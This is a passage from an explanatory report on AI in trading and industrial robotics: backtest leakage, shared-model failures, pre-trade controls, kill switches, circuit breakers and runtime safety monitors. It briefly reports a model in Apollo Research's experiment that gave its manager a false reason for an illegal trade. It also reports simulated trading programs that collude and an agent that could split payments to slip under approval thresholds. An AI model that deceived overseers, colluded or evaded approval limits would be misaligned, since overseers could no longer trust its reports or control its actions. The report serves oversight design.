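*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the effect with models whose training text stopped at known dates, comparing versions that could not have read about the test period with versions that could. With access to later text, the Sharpe ratio of one model's forecasts rose from 3.20 to 3.65. A second model's rose from 3.37 to 3.52, and its fine-tuned version's rose from 0.86 to 1.46. A fourth model, ChronoGPT, showed no gain, but its forecasts were weak to begin with.

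The bias therefore added between 4% and 70% to the ratio where it appeared, too wide a range for a firm to correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found instead that its models did better on reports published after their training data ended than on the full sample, which suggests that leakage was not the source of their profits. But that later period was less than a year long, so luck could have greatly affected the result.

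Corrections for the number of trials do not catch leakage. In an experiment in *What survives honest evaluation?*, a strategy that deliberately used future information had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the Deflated Sharpe Ratio and a second test for overfitting. Those tests check whether luck could explain a result, so they do not flag a strategy that succeeds because it uses future prices. The trading system in that paper therefore lets the agent use only tools that cannot access future data. Such tools can keep future data out of the agent's inputs, but they cannot remove what a language model learned in training.

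The cleanest remedy is to test the model on future prices, but this is slow. If a strategy achieves an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1, a tester needs about 2.7 years of results to rule out a true ratio of zero at the 95% level. The first Alpha Arena contest lasted about two and a half weeks, and over that period luck alone gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 4.6. The supplier may well have replaced a model by the time a firm has enough live data on it.

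### Markets respond and machinery mostly does not

A robot's physical surroundings generally do not adapt to what it learns. A box weighs the same after a robot has learned to lift it. Machinery wears and products change, but these changes are not attempts to defeat the controller. The main exception is people, who may walk closer to a robot once they trust it.

In a market, a successful strategy gives other traders a reason to copy it or trade against it. The investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky gave an example on a conference panel recorded in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). On some betting sites, people can bet on whether an official will say a particular word at a press conference. Bettors overestimated the chances that officials would say familiar words, so always betting "no" was profitable. About two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* published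 an article on this, many automated traders began making the same bet and the profit disappeared.

Even a backtest of the "no" strategy that was free of overfitting and leakage could have been out of date by the afternoon. Backtests also leave out other programs' reactions to the strategy's own orders, which no amount of past data can supply because they never happened. The 2010 flash crash exposed the danger of such reactions.

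### Ten systems or one system ten times

The calculations so far cover a single model. When several firms or machines use AI, the danger also depends on whether their models fail at the same time.

Suppose ten systems each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. In the first case, they fail independently. In the second, they all run the same model, and every failure comes from that model.

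| | Ten independent systems | Ten systems with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per 1,000 days | 10 | 10 |
| Days with at least one failure | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days on which two or more fail | About 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days on which all ten fail | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 1,000 |

Ten systems that share a model fail as often on average as ten with separate models, but their failures fall on fewer days, and all ten fail together. The total cost is the same if each failure only damages a package. But if each failure stops a dealer from buying bonds, sharing a model is much worse, because investors can still sell to nine dealers when one fails but have no one to sell to when all ten do.

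Most real systems are somewhere in between. If only 1% of each system's failures come from a shared cause, all ten will still fail together about once in 100,000 days, far more often than once in 10³⁰ days. Almost all the risk of a complete failure then comes from these common-cause failures, so improving each system on its own barely reduces it.

Buying different models helps less than it may seem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs each. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

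One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, as Littlewood and Strigini explain. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 7% of those and on none of the rest. Each then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 2 million inputs, but here they do so about once in 20,000. This can happen even if the versions share no code. For AI traders, the hard inputs might be the first minutes of a crash. For picking robots, they might be a new kind of shiny packaging.

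A firm also cannot easily check that its models fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and they fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about one in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

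### Monoculture and faster crises

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many organisations rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm without any sudden failure. In their model, firms choose job applicants from the same pool. An algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own judgement and still lead to worse choices overall when every firm uses it, because they all make the same mistakes about the same people. Lending has a similar structure. A borrower whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but that doesn't help if the second bank uses the same model.

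The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how a shared error could cause a wider crisis. If many banks used the same open-source component or data, an unnoticed flaw could lead them all to underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply. When the losses arrived, the banks would all cut lending at the same time. The Bank of England compares this with 2008, when many firms had mispriced the same kinds of debt without AI.

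Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, are more concerned with speed. In a crisis, each institution must decide whether to keep lending and holding its investments or to sell and hoard cash. If others are about to sell, the first to sell loses least. Human institutions may take days to gather information and decide. AI systems could do so in minutes, and if they have similar data and aims, they may make the same decision at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect crises to become faster and more severe, leaving central banks little time to calm the market.

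In their argument, the crisis could happen without any system malfunctioning, since selling early may be the right choice for each owner. Validating each model separately would therefore not prevent it. The same speed could also stabilise markets if the systems quickly identified a shock as minor and bought what others were selling. The theory explains why an outcome could arrive sooner, but it is less useful for predicting which outcome. In the fund run that Anand and colleagues simulated, the outcome depended on the kind of AI.

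Kedrosky's simulation, described at the Atlanta Fed panel, suggests that a small share of AI traders can produce such synchrony. When AI traders made up about 6% of the market and could observe one another, they rapidly converged and the market went through repeated crises. Kedrosky called the work experimental and did not set out its assumptions in the talk, so regulators could not use the 6% figure as a threshold.

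### The case for sharing models

Sharing a model also lets firms collect the hours required by the rule of three much faster. Suppose ten warehouse firms have 100 robots each. If every firm trains its own model, each needs 1,250 days to collect 3 million hours. If they share one model and pool their records, they need 125 days. A widely used model is also exposed to more unusual conditions sooner, and once one firm finds a fault, the supplier can fix it for everyone.

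If ten firms shared a model that failed a tenth as often as their separate models, they would have a tenth as many failures in total. All ten would still fail at once more often than firms with independent models, so a lower average failure rate does not show that the shared model is safer for markets. The pooled record also covers only what has already happened. In July 2024, a flawed update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company with many customers, caused IT outages worldwide despite the company's experience with earlier versions.

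Another reply is that firms using the same model can still behave differently, because they give it different data, prompts and goals. At the Atlanta Fed panel, the finance professor Thierry Foucault pointed to an online marketplace that offers investors more than 4,000 data sets. Two funds with the same algorithm could buy different data and receive different signals. The Bank of England also notes that markets could become less correlated if AI lets investment managers tailor portfolios to each client.

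Foucault presented this as an expectation, not a research finding, and it depends on funds choosing different data. If one data set proves more profitable than the rest, many funds will want it. At the same panel, Hariom Tatsat of Barclays recommended that firms use models from several suppliers for important decisions. The Knight and Leveson experiment suggests that this would reduce joint failures but leave more of them than if the models failed independently.

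The simulated fund run gives mixed evidence on this point. Copies of one language model made different choices even with identical prompts, but this was partly due to tiny numerical differences that a supplier could remove in an update. The Q-learning programs each learned from their own results and still ran on the fund together.

Diversity is harder to restore among robots than among funds. A fund may profit from a view its rivals don't share, but a warehouse operator usually wants every arm to handle a package the same way. Differences between sites may keep some robots from encountering the input that triggers a fault, but if that input is packaging that reaches every site, a shared model is likely to mishandle it at all of them.

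## Safety practices for trading algorithms and how they have performed

No practical amount of testing can show that a trading model will never send the wrong orders, so regulators require firms to add controls that work even when the model is wrong. A firm validates its models, tests the whole algorithm and releases it under tight limits. Automatic checks then screen each order, and staff monitor the results and can cancel all open orders. The exchange can halt trading if prices still move too far.

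In the EU, most of these duties come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept it in its own law when it left the EU. The main US counterpart, the SEC's 2010 Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system and covers less of the process.

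| Control | Who runs it | EU basis | US basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model validation | The firm's risk managers | RTS 6, once a year | Guidance for banks, not binding |
| Testing and staged release | The firm | RTS 6 | Industry guidance from 2015 |
| Pre-trade controls | The firm, any broker giving it access, and the exchange | RTS 6 and the rules for trading venues | Rule 15c3-5 |
| Live monitoring | The trader and a separate risk team | RTS 6 | Rule 15c3-5, in less detail |
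| Kill switch | The firm and the exchange | RTS 6 and the rules for trading venues | Not named in Rule 15c3-5 |
| Circuit breaker | The exchange | Rules for trading venues | Exchange rules and a joint plan for single shares |

### Model validation and the new US guidance

From 2011, US banks followed a letter known as SR 11-7 when they checked their models. The Federal Reserve replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with the other two federal bank regulators.

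The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks examine a model's design and data, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as markets change. It also recommends assessing models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and go wrong at the same time.

A footnote in the SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine-learning models are still covered. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to decide for themselves how to manage AI agents. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information on both technologies, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July note from the consultancy CRA. Such a request usually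 comes well before any new rule.

It may be hard to tell which models the guidance covers. FMSB describes a currency dealer that uses a language model to score the news and a conventional model to forecast prices from the score. The guidance covers the forecasting model but may not cover the scoring model. That depends on whether a language model that outputs only a number counts as generative AI, a term the guidance does not define.

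The exclusion also weakens an argument FMSB made in February 2026. FMSB saw no clear need for separate AI rules in trading, partly because SR 11-7 and its UK equivalent applied to all kinds of models. Two months later, the US guidance no longer covered all of them.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance is a weak safeguard. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. The guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to start using a model before it is validated, while considering limits on its use or closer monitoring. The bank then depends on its other controls until validation is complete.

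The UK equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, and it does not exclude generative AI. Most hedge funds and specialist trading firms fall outside both the UK and the US guidance.

RTS 6 applies to specialist trading firms. Each year, a firm's risk managers write a validation report on its algorithms, controls and compliance. Internal auditors check the report and senior managers approve it. But this validation is a review of whether the firm's systems and procedures are adequate, and a firm can complete it without stating how often its model is wrong.

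### Testing and staged release

EU firms must test a trading algorithm before they first use it and again after any substantial update. They have to check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in a stressed market. The European Commission requires firms to run these tests on systems separate from those used for live trading. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record who made each change and who approved it. An algorithm that only picks investments is exempt if people then place the orders by hand.

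Once a year the firm also tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This shows whether the systems can handle a busy day, but an algorithm that sells when it should buy could still pass.

Learned models make it harder to say what counts as an update. ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 lists retraining among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. A firm that followed this literally would have to retest constantly if its model adjusted itself all day. It could freeze the model, release new versions on a schedule and test each one, but the model would then adapt more slowly, which may defeat its purpose. FMSB concedes that a highly autonomous trading program would strain the existing rules on testing.

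When a firm releases an algorithm, RTS 6 requires limits on how many instruments it trades, on the price, value and number of its orders, on its positions, and on how many venues it uses. A firm might let a new model trade the shares of five companies in small amounts for a month. Twenty trading days without a malfunction are weak evidence of reliability, because the rule of three then supports only a claim of no more than one malfunction in about seven days. The limits are more useful for reducing the losses from an early malfunction.

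### One order too large, or many in the wrong direction

ESMA lists five pre-trade controls that firms must normally have. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. Two caps limit an order's value and its number of shares or contracts. A message limit restricts how many orders and changes the firm can send, and an execution throttle stops a strategy after a set number of repetitions. Under Rule 15c3-5, US brokers must reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, orders that look like duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit.

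Suppose a model trades a €50 share in orders of 1,000, worth €50,000 each. The firm caps each order at €500,000, limits the model's position to €2 million in either direction, and stops the model if it loses €50,000 in a day.

The model sends an order for 100,000 shares, a hundred times the intended number. The order is worth €5 million, so the cap on order value blocks it before it reaches the exchange, and the firm loses nothing.

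The next day, a data supplier reverses the sign of an indicator, and the model sells 1,000 shares every second at the market price when it should be buying. Each order is well under the cap, and one order a second is far below any sensible message limit. The throttle does not stop it either, because the firm has set it high enough for an ordinary busy day. ESMA also expects firms to compare the total of small orders with the large order they came from, but this model originates each order itself, so there is no larger order.

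After 40 seconds the model has sold €2 million of shares that the firm does not own, and the position limit blocks the next order. If the price then rises by 1%, the firm loses €20,000.

With only the loss limit, the model would keep selling as long as the price stayed flat. After 200 seconds it would have sold €10 million of shares, and a 0.5% rise would then cost €50,000 and trigger the limit. The firm would still have to buy back the shares, probably pushing the price up further.

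Neither the loss limit nor the position limit catches a model that quotes slightly bad prices in both directions. If the model loses 10 cents a share each time it buys and resells 1,000 shares, each round trip costs €100. Twenty round trips a day cost €2,000, which is far below the loss limit, and the position returns to zero every time. Over 250 trading days the firm loses €500,000 without setting off any control. The firm would notice only if it compared the model's prices with later market prices.

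Position limits are essential for a learned model that can send many orders. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits on market and credit risk and to block orders that would breach them. The US capital limit can be much looser in practice because it applies to the broker or the customer as a whole. One model could build a position far larger than it normally holds without coming close to that limit.

#### Blocks that a trader can override

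Firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override and must not be able to avoid by splitting an order. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks with lower thresholds, and suggests that a trader should have to do something deliberate to override one, such as retyping the order's details. That would have been harder to do without thinking than dismissing the warnings in the Citigroup case.

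Firms also have to choose the thresholds for these blocks, and ESMA asks them to consider every signal an AI model might generate when they do. A cap based on last year's orders could be wrong for a retrained model, which might trade in different sizes.

ESMA and FMSB differ on where firms should place hard limits on orders. ESMA prefers them in the algorithm's own code where possible, so that an oversized order cannot enter it. FMSB wants the controls outside the AI, at the gateway to the market. A limit inside the algorithm is quick and hard for a trader to avoid, but a faulty update to the algorithm can also disable the limit. Knight Capital lost control of its router after moving the counter used to stop an old function. A firm can use both kinds of limit, but only the one at the gateway is independent of the algorithm.

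### The record of pre-trade controls

After a mistyped Citigroup order caused a flash crash in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had the controls, but the way they set and supervised them was often inconsistent and "not always robust".

US enforcement cases show more clearly what goes wrong. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for setting order size limits too high to be of much use. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, about 63 days of trading. The SEC linked the weak controls to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

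In 2013, a software error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges. According to the SEC, staff had lifted automatic blocks that would have stopped many of them. Goldman paid $7 million over the incident in 2015. Both firms had formal controls, which a checklist would have recorded as present.

These cases do not show how often the controls work, because regulators investigate only when orders get through. ESMA now expects firms to count how many times each control has blocked an order. If regulators published the totals, they would be the first good evidence of how many errors the controls catch, provided firms separated errors from legitimate large orders.

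### Monitoring and the firm's kill switch

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk team to monitor it as it trades. ESMA does not consider the head of the trading desk independent, and it doubts that an IT department has enough authority to challenge a trader. The regulation also requires alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. At the rate of Knight's malfunction, about 7,500 trades could have gone through before the first alert, and a person would then have had to read it.

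A separate system checks for market manipulation. FMSB describes how a reinforcement learning program might learn, without being told to, that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps it trade on better terms. Each order might be within every limit, so the manipulation would show only in the pattern of orders. RTS 6 allows surveillance alerts to arrive as late as the following day, so the program could manipulate prices for a whole day before anyone knew.

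If monitoring reveals a fault, the firm can use its kill switch. RTS 6 requires the firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping the rest. According to ESMA, a firm that rents its software must be able to use the kill switch without the supplier's consent.

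Exchanges have a similar power. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017; text from the legal database Better Regulation) requires each trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders and suspend the member's access, including at a regulator's request. This matters when a firm's own systems have failed so badly that it cannot use its kill switch.

A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. In the wrong-direction example, the firm would still owe €2 million of shares after pressing it. Stopping can even add risk if the program has made only one of two offsetting trades, such as buying a share but not yet selling the matching future. A person then has to finish the trade by hand, probably in a moving market.

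There is little public evidence on how well kill switches work. Citigroup's trader needed about 14 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel the orders, although cancelling was technically easy. For most failures, faster detection would probably save more money than a faster switch.

### Circuit breakers in 2015, 2016 and 2020

A circuit breaker pauses trading to give buyers time to return and firms time to check their programs. In the US, trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds. Trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

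The SEC's research staff counted 1,278 trading pauses under the bands, in 471 shares and funds, on 24 August 2015, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 1,000 points soon after the market opened. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket. Some of the underlying shares were paused or had not yet opened, so dealers could not calculate that value reliably. Many stopped trading the funds, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. The pauses protected individual securities but made others harder to price. Exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

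The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen at least 7% as investors reacted to Covid-19. The index fell further by the close on the 9th, 12th and 16th, ending down 7.6%, 9.5% and 12.0%, but on the 18th it recovered to a loss of 5.2%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the breaker had worked as intended, and found no sign that investors had rushed to sell as the index neared the threshold.

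The main theoretical objection to circuit breakers is the magnet effect, in which investors who expect trading to stop soon rush to sell before it does. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, shows in a model that a breaker can increase volatility near the threshold and so make a halt more likely.

China seems to have experienced this in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5%, and almost as soon as trading resumed the fall reached 7%. The market had traded for less than half an hour that day, and the authorities suspended the system that evening. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the US, which may explain much of the difference.

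The four US halts cannot show what would have happened without a circuit breaker, and the working group's members ran the markets they were judging. On this evidence, circuit breakers are safe to use if the thresholds are far apart and trading restarts in an orderly way, but it is uncertain how much they reduce losses.

Trading halts may also work less well for AI traders. A pause gives a fund manager time to read the news and reconsider, but an automated program whose inputs have not changed will send the same orders when trading resumes, unless its owner uses the pause to inspect it.

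### Explaining a model or limiting what it can do

FMSB prefers that firms monitor and limit a complex model's outputs rather than explain them. Tracing an output back to particular inputs may become impossible, but a firm can always measure whether a forecast was accurate.

ESMA, by contrast, says trading algorithms should be explainable. It bases this on the RTS 6 requirement that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms operate. The firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

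The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a general understanding of a model requires much less than an explanation of every order. A compliance officer could know that a model buys after good news and sells when its position grows too large, without knowing why it bought a particular share at 10:42. That knowledge would have been enough to question the model with the reversed indicator.

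Explaining a model's decisions matters more when limits do not measure the harm. One of FMSB's examples is a pricing model that uses a dealer's notes on its clients to set each client's price. Every price could be within the permitted range even if similar clients in different regions received different terms. If one of them complained, the dealer would have to show that the difference was fair, and a record of blocked orders would not help.

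Trading limits and explanations of a program's decisions would not easily expose the colluding programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated. An explanation of one program alone would show only that it trades cautiously. A regulator would learn more by comparing the behaviour of several firms' programs.

A model's explanation of its own decisions can also be false, as when GPT-4 gave its manager a false reason for an illegal trade in Apollo Research's experiment. A firm that relied on such explanations would be trusting the component it was trying to check. For runaway orders, FMSB has the stronger argument, because a limit works even if nobody understands the fault. For slow losses and unfair prices, firms also need to study outcomes and sometimes the model's reasons.

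### Official proposals for AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft recommendations on AI in June 2026. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is not binding. According to Reuters, the draft called for limits on what AI agents can do and for human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value. It also suggested that firms might adapt their personnel procedures and treat agents as "synthetic employees".

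The final version followed on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and wants clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB dropped the comparison with employees and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

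PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final text also notes that an agent's abilities can change when it receives new tools or prompts. A firm's test results could therefore become outdated even if the underlying model does not change.

Like a cap on order size, an approval threshold for individual payments does not limit their total. If an agent needs permission for payments above €100,000, it can still make fifty payments of €90,000, worth €4.5 million, without approval. The approval requirement also needs to apply to the running total, as a position limit does.

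#### A kill switch for the whole market

All the controls that firms run are also limited because each firm sees only its own orders. In June 2026 Breeden asked whether the market needs a market-wide kill switch that could restrict or halt trading when faulty AI models set off a crash. Breeden presented this as a question for research, along with whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough and whether the agents' goals could include public policy aims.

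Other officials had already described risks that such a switch might guard against. Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that trading programs based on deep learning might learn to amplify shocks because market instability is profitable. He recommended careful training, monitoring and control. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that AI agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation, fuelling bubbles and crashes. Both were describing possible future risks, and FMSB reports no such programs in today's wholesale markets.

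The main objection to a market-wide switch that stops every AI trading program is that it would also remove buyers. Suppose investors and dealers are offering to buy 10,000 shares at close to the current price, and AI programs account for 8,000 of those. If several faulty programs sell 3,000 shares, there are still buyers for another 7,000. If the authorities stop every AI program, they prevent the faulty sales but leave buyers for only 2,000 shares. There would then be too few buyers if the announcement frightened human investors into trying to sell 2,500. In the 2010 crash, some of the worst prices came after ordinary buyers had switched off their systems.

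The calculation changes if most AI programs share a fault and are selling, because shutting them off would then remove few buyers. An official would have only minutes to judge which situation applied. A switch that everyone knew about might also have its own magnet effect, as traders hurried to sell before they lost access.

Stopping only the faulty programs would avoid much of this, and EU exchanges can already suspend individual members at a regulator's request. But the authorities would first have to identify the programs. Firms can link each order to an algorithm, but that does not show whether the algorithm contains a learned model, or whether two firms' algorithms depend on the same one. An inventory of shared models, prepared before a crisis, would make a targeted shutdown more practical.

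Breeden's wording also allows exchanges to limit AI programs rather than stop them completely. Exchanges could slow them down, or accept only orders that reduce their existing positions. Programs that had sold too much could then still buy shares back. Nobody has tested such a rule in a real crisis, though simulated markets would be a sensible place to start.

### Traders and agents outside the rules

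A private investor who runs a trading bot at home does not have to validate or test it under RTS 6. If the investor trades through a firm that gives direct electronic access to an exchange, that firm must apply its own pre-trade controls to the orders. ESMA holds the firm solely responsible when the client is not a regulated investment firm. US brokers must also screen their customers' orders under Rule 15c3-5. These checks protect the market from enormous orders and the broker from unpaid debts, but they do little for the investor, whose bot can lose all the money in the account through orders of ordinary size.

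Crypto agents that trade from their own wallets can avoid even these checks. RTS 6 covers financial instruments, which include crypto futures but not most tokens, and many crypto markets never halt. On 10 October 2025, crypto exchanges' automatic systems closed, in roughly a day, about $19 billion of positions built with borrowed money. This shows how fast automatic selling can trigger more selling where nothing halts trading, although no AI failure caused it.

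Some professional trading also falls outside the EU rules. The currency dealer in FMSB's example trades spot foreign exchange (currencies for immediate delivery), which EU law does not class as a financial instrument. The dealer has independent controls on size, price and position, as a large bank normally would, but RTS 6 does not require them for this business. A smaller currency firm could run the same kind of learned model with fewer limits.

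Payments by AI agents need different protections from trades because a mistaken purchase, such as the wrong holiday, does not pass through an exchange. According to Breeden, the UK Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt to these agents. One open question is how a customer gives consent for a series of purchases. Until those rules exist, a spending limit set by the customer or the bank may be the only control that works regardless of what the agent buys.

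## Safety practices for industrial robots and plants and how they have performed

Engineers protect people from machinery in much the same way whether or not a learned model controls it. They list the ways the machine could hurt someone, design out as many as they can, and add separate protective functions for the rest. Functional safety is the discipline of making those functions work when people need them. Its main advantage over the controls on trading algorithms is that it sets a maximum allowable rate of dangerous failure for each protective function, while no rule sets such a rate for a position limit or a kill switch.

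### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) outlines the procedure in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Engineers identify the situations that could injure or kill someone and assess the danger of each. They use stricter development methods for the most dangerous situations to avoid systematic errors, such as a mistake in the specification. They also calculate whether random component faults, such as a relay that sticks, are rare enough.

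The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or minimise them through design, then to protect people from the danger that remains, and only then to rely on warnings, training and protective equipment. For a robot that loads parts, the designer might choose an arm too weak to crush a hand. If the parts are too heavy for such an arm, the designer adds a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens, and cannot use a warning sign instead.

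Designers grade each protective function by performance level, from a to e, under the standard ISO 13849-1. The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. IEC 61508 defines a parallel scale, the safety integrity level (SIL).

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure | Corresponding SIL |
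|---|---|---|---|
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3 |

A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the safety function from working when someone needed it. The rate applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, so designers add the rates of the parts. If a light curtain contributes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the safety controller 5 × 10⁻⁹ and the contactors 3 × 10⁻⁸, the total is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which falls within level e. Replacing the light curtain with a sensor that has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would lower the whole chain to level d, however reliable the other parts were.

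A process plant's shutdown system may go years without being triggered, so engineers usually rate it by the probability that it fails when needed. That probability is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 at safety integrity level (SIL) 1, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 at SIL 2, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 at SIL 3.

The quality of a controller matters even when a shutdown system protects the plant. Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure in a vessel reach a dangerous level once every ten years, and the company will accept a rupture no more than once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the company installs a learned controller that lets the pressure reach that level once a year, ruptures become ten times as likely with the same shutdown system, at one in 1,000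 years.

Under IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, designers may not assume that a controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it meets the requirements for safety systems. By the rule of three, a learned controller would need to run for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure to show a rate that low. The AI at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant has run for a little over 35,000 hours.

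### Keeping the learned controller outside the protective function

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) states that it is difficult to explain a machine-learning function's behavior or guarantee its performance. Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the learned model out of the protective function. For example, a light curtain can stop a robot arm regardless of what the picking model commands. The supplier can then update the model without repeating the calculation for the protective chain, as long as the arm's speed, load and reach stay within the limits the designer assumed.

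A safety stop of this kind normally responds to an event, such as a person crossing the beams. Runtime assurance checks the complex controller's commands as it works. A simple monitor, which engineers can verify, checks whether each command could take the machine out of a safe region. If it could, a simple backup controller takes over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in 2001.

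Suppose a learned model moves a robot arm towards another machine at 1 metre per second and sends a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor accepts one more command, the arm can travel 0.1 metres before the next check and another 0.2 metres while braking, so the monitor must order the arm to brake once the gap is down to 0.3 metres. Engineers don't need to know anything about the model to prove that this rule prevents a collision, but the position reading, the timing and the braking distance must be right.

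The backup has to work from every state in which it might take over. Braking is usually enough for a robot arm bolted to the floor. In a reactor where chemicals produce heat, the backup may have to keep cooling water flowing for hours, and the monitor must act while there is still time for the cooling to work. A monitor that acts earlier gives more protection but interrupts production more often.

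The best practical evidence for runtime assurance comes from aviation. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up if the pilot does not react in time. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system overrides a person rather than a learned model, but the same principle applies to both, which is that designers can guard against a dangerous action without predicting why it might happen.

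Flying into the ground is also an unusually easy danger to define. Monitors work well for distance, speed, force and pressure because ordinary sensors can measure them. It is much harder to write a simple rule that stops a robot from putting a solvent bottle in the wrong cupboard.

### The distance between a person and a robot

If no fence separates people from a robot, the robot has to stop before anyone can reach it. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between them, and the robot slows or stops when that distance becomes too short. ISO places the calculation of the minimum distance in a mandatory annex to its robot standard. In simplified form, it adds up:

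(person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time)) + (robot's speed × reaction time) + stopping distance + margin

As an illustration, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. A margin of 0.2 metres covers measurement errors and the reach of a hand:

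1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres

If the camera software needs another 0.3 seconds to recognise the person, both of them keep moving during that time, and the distance becomes:

1.6 × (0.4 + 0.4) + 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.08 metres

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the distance people must keep from the robot. The robot model π0 could add 0.6 seconds, from its half-second cycle and up to 0.1 seconds of computing. If it were also used to detect people, they would have to stay 2.86 metres away.

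The robot can compensate for slow perception by moving slowly. At 0.25 metres per second with the same braking force, it stops in 0.1 seconds over about 1 centimetre. The distance it must keep from a person falls to 0.56 metres, or 1.11 metres with the slower camera software. However, each movement takes four times as long, which reduces output.

### When AI detects the people

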